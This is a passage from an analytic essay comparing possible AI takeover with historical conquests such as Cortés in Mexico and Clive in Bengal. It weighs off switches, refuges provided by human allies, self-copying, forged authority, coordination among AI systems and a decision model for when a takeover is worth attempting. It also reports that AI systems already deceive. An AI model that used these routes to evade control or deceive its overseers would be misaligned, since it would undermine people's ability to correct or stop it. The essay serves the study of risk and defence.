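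METR's and Epoch's tasks also lack an enemy. Nobody in them changes sides halfway through, and a model that makes a mistake can often try again. Cortés relied on unreliable information from people who wanted to use him or kill him, and one bad decision could have destroyed his expedition. Succeeding half the time would not be enough in a campaign where many steps have to go right in a row.

### Is deception ahead of competence?

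Present AI systems only partly fit the view that deceptive skill will arrive before takeover competence. They began to deceive early, without anyone training them to, and often do it deliberately. But they do not yet seem to gain much by it, and the most persuasive chatbots rely more on presenting many facts than on lying. Their technical competence does not lag behind their deceptive skill, at least in software. Their main weakness is judgement about open-ended problems and, though the evidence is thinner, about other agents.

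Feedback probably explains much of this pattern. AI developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Short-term persuasion also gives quick feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts which reply will change someone's mind. Nobody has tens of thousands of records showing whether an ally stayed loyal for two years, so the ability to judge loyalty may take longer to train.

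The gap could still close quickly. Two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, just over seven doublings from a horizon of 27 hours. At the current pace METR measures, those doublings would take about 26 months. That calculation applies to software tasks with checkable answers, and work inside AI companies appears to be harder. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that estimates based on METR's results are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own employees' tasks, both at an 80 per cent success rate. That difference is about five doublings, or 18 months at the same pace. Naam thinks the delay will be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the forecasts.

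If judgement about people improved at a similar rate, AI systems might spend only a few years able to deceive people but unable to plan a takeover. No current test measures this judgement over months of contact with people who have something to lose, so it could improve a lot before anyone noticed.

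## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

An AI that judged people as well as Cortés did would still be in a different position. It would have no soldiers of its own, and it would run on machines owned by the people it was trying to overpower. But it could work in thousands of places at once, and many of its opponents would have chosen to use it.

### Machines that other people own

Cortés's men could fight for themselves from the day they landed, whereas an AI runs in data centres, which its opponents can unplug or bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) argues that states already deter one another from trying to dominate AI because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. Any state that tried could expect its rivals to hack the project or even attack its data centres. The paper is about competition between states, but a data centre is no harder to hit when the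 AI inside it is out of control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that people keep a physical way to shut down all large-scale power generation quickly, one that hacking alone could not bypass. This is meant to let people regain control, though at extreme cost, when they otherwise could not. The paper says it is unclear which organisations could manage such an ambitious programme.

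Others doubt that an off switch would work. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a superintelligent AI might copy itself across the internet, leaving no central switch. If it also ran power grids and the financial system, shutting it down could do enormous damage. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that it could gain resources by hacking, or deter a shutdown by threatening retaliation. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who calls the world's existing machines technological "dry powder" because easily reprogrammed devices control them. An AI that could seize those devices would not need its own army.

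Most of these replies assume a superintelligence, so they do not show that an AI with moderate advantages could do the same. Copies also need suitable computers to run on.

In Tenochtitlan, Cortés's men also depended on their opponents for food, and they survived their expulsion only because they could retreat to Tlaxcala. An AI would need a similar refuge, with computers and electricity that its opponents could not reach. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers or buy property for it, which the authorities might find hard to detect because people would be the legal owners. A friendly government could offer much better protection. Dependence on other people's hardware therefore makes takeover harder mainly at the beginning, before the AI has such an ally.

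The conquistadors could also claim to speak for a distant king. An AI may speak for the company or ministry that uses it, but that authority is easier to check. Moctezuma could not ask Charles V whether Cortés had permission to be there, whereas an official who receives a strange order from an AI can call the minister. The AI might fake the minister's voice, so the check works only if officials have a secure way to reach the minister.

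### Opponents who have studied the newcomer

In an AI takeover, the defenders may be the side with more experience. No AI has experience of taking over the world, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, while people build AI systems and can test them as often as they like. They can also read about Cortés, whom Atahualpa had never heard of. Matthew Barnett, who had argued that disease explained the American conquests, makes a similar case in *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024). He expects people to shape AI systems deliberately, inspect them and select the ones they trust, with regulation increasing as the systems begin to have large effects.

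Watching newcomers closely does not always reveal what they will do later. Moctezuma's watchers could report how many Spaniards had landed, but not how they would behave once they had allies. Tests of an AI have the same limit if the AI behaves well only because it is weak. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that a superintelligent AI might make hiding its existence a priority. Even so, the defenders clearly benefit from being able to study AI. Unlike the Mexica with Cortés, developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and retrain the model if they find a problem.

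News also travels much faster now than it did when reports helped Japan prepare for Western warships. If an AI seized a city, people everywhere would hear within minutes. Fast news protects better against open attack than against gradual takeover, because an AI that slowly gained influence by advising a government might never do anything newsworthy.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In Mexico, the few people who could translate between the two sides worked for Cortés. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people facing a persuasive AI to have help of their own. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the premises of several experts' arguments, he predicts that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker, which will block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

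An assistant of this kind might have saved Omichund from Clive's false treaty. It would have protected Mir Jafar less, because he wanted what Clive was offering. A loyal assistant might have helped him negotiate better terms, unless it also warned him how hard the Company would be to remove. Filters protect people better against lies than against offers that suit them, and the conquerors won many allies by offering them things they wanted.

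Carlsmith argues more broadly in a 2025 essay that the first superintelligent AI would not arrive in today's world, because somewhat weaker systems would already have spent time strengthening cybersecurity and testing ways to monitor it. Rival projects might also have systems nearly as capable. Carlsmith is unsure how much of an advantage superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

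This defence depends on the weaker systems staying loyal. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look "quite dire" if they joined the attacker, or if each stopped working for people and pursued its own aims. The Mexica had a similar problem with their subject cities. Carlsmith suggests giving some of the work to systems without long-term aims, since tasks such as searching code for hidden weaknesses do not seem to need such aims.

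### A region is not the world

Every successful conqueror in these cases had help from outside the region he attacked, which would not be available to anyone trying to take the whole world. The remaining independent states would also have more reason to unite as the conqueror gained power, as Walker's neighbours did against him in Central America.

An AI could partly make up for its disadvantages by copying itself instead of waiting for ships, and by working in many countries at once instead of conquering them one by one. But no empire has covered the world, so the conquests cannot show that a small group could overcome the last resistance. They are better evidence that an AI could take over one country, which might be disastrous enough, than that it could take over all of them.

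### What an AI has that Cortés lacked

Cortés could not be in two places at once, and leaving Alvarado in charge of Tenochtitlan nearly destroyed him. An AI could leave a copy of itself in charge instead, but the copies would probably share the same faults, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all.

An AI could also speak to every potential ally in their own language, without relying on two interpreters as Cortés did. It could negotiate with thousands of people in the time he needed for one meeting, and draw on written accounts of past conquests. These abilities would help most with recruiting, because the allies would still make decisions and move supplies at human speed.

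One critic argues that writers of takeover scenarios ignore such delays. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and advanced weapons need factories, materials and repeated tests as well as intelligence. A reader replied that a superintelligence could manage with far fewer experiments. He guessed that getting from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take between a day and five years, a range too wide to be much help in planning a defence.

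The argument from the conquistadors does not require such weapons. In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo suggested a rifle that uses a camera to fire only when the bullet will hit, so a soldier could shoot without leaving cover. An AI that supplied an army with improvements like this might give it an advantage comparable to the one the Spanish had from their armour. Kokotajlo also said an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military.

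An AI's greatest advantage may be that people want to use it. Barnett expects AI systems to work with people everywhere and to befriend hundreds of millions of them. He finds this more reassuring than the usual comparisons with aliens, and it does give people many chances to notice bad behaviour. But it also gives the AI access that Cortés had to win by force or trickery. The East India Company is a closer precedent because it had long traded in Bengal. An AI may also become harder to remove as people come to rely on it.

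### Would AI systems side with one another?

Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while they compete. The Spaniards managed something similar, but largely because deserting to the Mexica would have left them much worse off. AI systems might have no such reason to stay together.

Carlsmith describes two reasons why AI systems might cooperate against people. They could share long-term goals, or they could make a deal that each expects to serve its own goals. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, but even they might not, since each copy could want power for itself. Systems from different companies may differ more, because their developers use different training methods. Developers can also make deals harder to make by monitoring what the systems send each other.

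Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite against humans. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that a future war of world conquest would more likely set one coalition of AIs and humans against another, and that it would be hard to call this an AI takeover. The conquest of Mexico suggests that such a war could still end in a takeover, since Indigenous people fought on both sides there too and the Spaniards ended up ruling all of them.

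Disunity among AI systems therefore helps people only if they can exploit it. For example, they could promise not to delete an AI if it exposes a plot, but the AI would have to believe them. If it did, a conspiracy of many different systems would be much easier to break than Cortés's expedition was, though a conspiracy of copies with the same aims might be harder to break.

### Would people accept an AI as an ally?

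The critic who raised the problem of weapons also doubts that an AI could win followers. Leaders such as Napoleon and Genghis Khan inspired loyalty through their presence, speeches and achievements, and an AI that communicates by text or video may struggle to do the same. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money.

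The reader who defended takeover scenarios answered that many people without a title have held power by influencing the official ruler, although some lost it when the ruler stopped listening. He also thought people would form personal relationships with an AI and trust it.

Personal devotion mattered less in the conquests than the critic's examples suggest. Bengal's bankers did not have to be devoted to Clive to want his army. A government losing a war might likewise accept an AI's help because it was useful, and might think of the AI as a tool rather than an ally. That would make the alliance easier to form, because nobody would have to trust a foreign power. It would also leave people in command at first, and they could stop using the AI if they noticed it acting for itself. AI probably has an advantage over the conquerors in getting people to accept its help, though not yet in getting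 them to obey it.

A reputation for betrayal could hurt an AI more than it hurt the Spaniards. If one copy betrayed its partners, people might reasonably stop trusting every other copy. But they might treat the betrayal as a fault that the next version had corrected. Concern for its reputation would also give an AI a reason to keep its word only until late in a takeover, when it no longer needs anybody's trust.

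### When is a risky takeover worth attempting?

The comparison so far concerns whether an AI could win, but the conquistadors may be especially misleading about whether it would try. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), also by Carlsmith, describes five things that affect this choice: how much the AI values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be with its best alternative to takeover.

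Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on assuming that success would be easy and almost certain. An AI in that position could ignore the consequences of failure, and if it disliked lying or killing, it could look for another route to power. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith uses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make a single paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive.

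A simple version of the calculation shows how much uncertainty matters. Let *S* be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of the best peaceful alternative. If *B* lies between *F* and *S*, an AI that maximises expected value should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than

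(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The values in this table are invented.

| Situation | *S* | *F* | *B* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| It strongly dislikes the deception required | 80 | 0 | 60 | 75% |
| Allies demand a large share of the power | 70 | 0 | 60 | 86% |
| Failure would be far worse | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| It expects people to replace it soon | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

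An AI with only moderate advantages would have fewer routes to power than one with larger advantages, and most of them would involve deceiving people or sharing the gains. War might also damage what the AI wanted, as it damaged the city Cortés wanted at Tenochtitlan. So while the conquests make takeover by a weaker AI look possible, they also make it less certain that the AI would want to try.

The conquistadors were unusually willing to gamble, since many leaders were in debt and their expeditions attracted men who would take great risks to get rich. AI developers try to train systems with different priorities, and Carlsmith thinks even imprecise training against deception and harm might be enough in some cases. He therefore recommends working on both the AI's motives and its options, much as societies prevent crime by teaching children that it is wrong and making it hard to get away with.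 A more pessimistic reader expected an AI's values to overlap so little with ours that it would see almost no value in a peaceful alternative, which would put it near the bottom row of the table.

Barnett argued that even a self-interested AI would usually do better by peaceful means. It could sell its services and buy what it wanted, and a violent attempt would unite other AIs and people against it. Kokotajlo replied that people should also worry about takeovers that are neither violent nor illegal. He imagined AI systems spreading an ideology so compelling that people would accept starvation so that the robot economy could keep growing. Barnett conceded that his argument did not address a peaceful takeover in which people gradually handed over control.

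The history supports Barnett only while the defenders are strong. The Portuguese settled for trade with Ming China after losing to its fleet, but the East India Company took Bengal, despite profitable trade there, once it had allies at the nawab's court.

### One analogy against another

People who reject the comparison with Cortés can find others. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving its design over decades, without first developing a general theory of safety. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 per cent, but Allende could do little to stop the armed forces from turning on him. For a gradual loss of control, Chin uses the "flash crash" of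 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares in less than half an hour, though nobody had planned it.

Each comparison draws attention to a different danger, or to none. Cortés was an outsider who recruited his hosts' enemies, while Chile's generals already controlled the army. An AI with a trusted role in government might be more like the generals. The turbojet is a reasonable model for technical faults that engineers can find and fix, but not for an AI that makes alliances.

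In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett complains that people choose such comparisons for the impression they create. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has relayed a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee that could tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why nobody compares AI to a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows it is logically possible for an AI to turn on its makers, but not that this is likely, and he wants detailed arguments about AI itself. A reader objected that Barnett's own forecast, which he called a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, was also reasoning by analogy, just with more steps.

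Kokotajlo agrees that analogies are weak evidence. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he distinguishes them from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases that forecasters use to calculate how often something happens. He describes an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", because it can rest on a few loosely similar cases. A rule of thumb from the same debate is that a new case does not belong in a reference class if it differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. An AI does not belong in a class with Cortés, Pizarro and Clive by this rule, because all three were human commanders with soldiers and an AI is much less like any of them than they were like each other.

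We cannot estimate how likely an AI takeover is from the conquests. Even a complete list of expeditions would give only the success rate of human invaders. The probability for AI would also depend on how often capable systems had a chance to take over and how often they chose to try.

But a single case can refute a claim that something is impossible. The conquest of Bengal refutes the claim that a conqueror must first be more powerful than everyone else. Someone could still claim that no AI could take over the whole world without that advantage, which no past conquest refutes. They would then need to explain why AI or the world as a whole is different, for example because the AI would depend on its opponents' hardware or have no outside source of help.

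A precedent can also help researchers decide what to investigate. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover seldom explain the physical steps involved. The conquests suggest some of those steps, including finding a first ally and a base that opponents cannot reach. Researchers can study how an AI might take each step today and how people could stop it.
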